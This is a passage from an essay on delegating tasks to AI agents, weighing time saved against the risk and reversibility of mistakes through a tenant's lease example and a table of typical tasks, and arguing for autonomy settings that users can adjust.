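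Suppose the tenant doesn't enjoy writing to landlords. She would need three hours to contest some clauses herself, or one hour to brief an agent and check its letter. There is a 20 per cent chance that she would make a mistake, and a 10 per cent chance that the agent would make one and she would miss it. Either mistake would take ten hours to sort out. Delegating would therefore save her two hours of work and an expected one hour of fixing mistakes, or three hours in total.

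Now suppose that a mistake could cost her the flat, which she values at 200 hours of effort. Suppose also that she has legal training and would make a mistake only 5 per cent of the time, while the agent's letter still contains a missed mistake 10 per cent of the time. Delegating saves the same two hours but adds ten hours of expected loss, so she is better off writing the letter herself.

The terms of the sum depend on features of the task, which vary a good deal. The entries below are judgements about typical cases:

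| Task | Can the user check it? | Do preferences vary? | Can she undo a mistake? | Who does it better? | Value of doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that a test exposes | Mostly | Little | Usually | Often the agent | Mainly for learners |
| Sort receipts for expenses | Yes | Little | Until she submits them | Similar | Low |
| Book a flight | Yes | Yes | Often at a cost | Similar | Low |
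| Contest a lease | Partly | Yes | Not after signing | Depends on the tenant | Usually low |
| Choose how to measure a farm's productivity | No single right answer | Yes | Until someone acts on it | Neither | An independent opinion |
| Write a song for pleasure | By ear | Yes | Yes | Beside the point | High |

The bug and the receipts are good tasks to hand over completely because the user can state what she wants in a sentence, and a test or a total will reveal most mistakes. Software can also do some of the checking, which matters if she is running several agents at once.

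Flights are different because only some travellers will pay more to avoid a 5 a.m. departure. An agent that has learned the user's habits, as Maes hoped, could choose well most of the time. It should still show her the times and the price before it pays, since checking them takes a few seconds and a refund may be impossible. For the lease, she also has to say which clauses she cares about before the agent writes to anyone.

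If the board wants the analyst's own opinion, the choice of measure is the hardest part to delegate, even to a very capable agent, though the agent can still do all the calculations. With the song, mistakes do no harm and an agent might write a better one, but the last column matters more than everything else.

Progress in AI affects these features unevenly. It changes whether a person or an AI does a task better, sometimes within months. It can make checking easier, when an agent supplies tests and sources, or harder, when the remaining mistakes are subtle. It does little to make a signed lease easier to cancel, and it doesn't remove differences in preference, such as whether travellers like early flights.

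A single setting for how much an agent may do by itself therefore poorly suits anyone who uses it for several kinds of work. Wheeler and colleagues suggest letting people set separately how much the agent does, how involved they are, who leads and who has the final say. A tenant could choose these settings for her lease in a few minutes, and she might reasonably want the agent to propose them.
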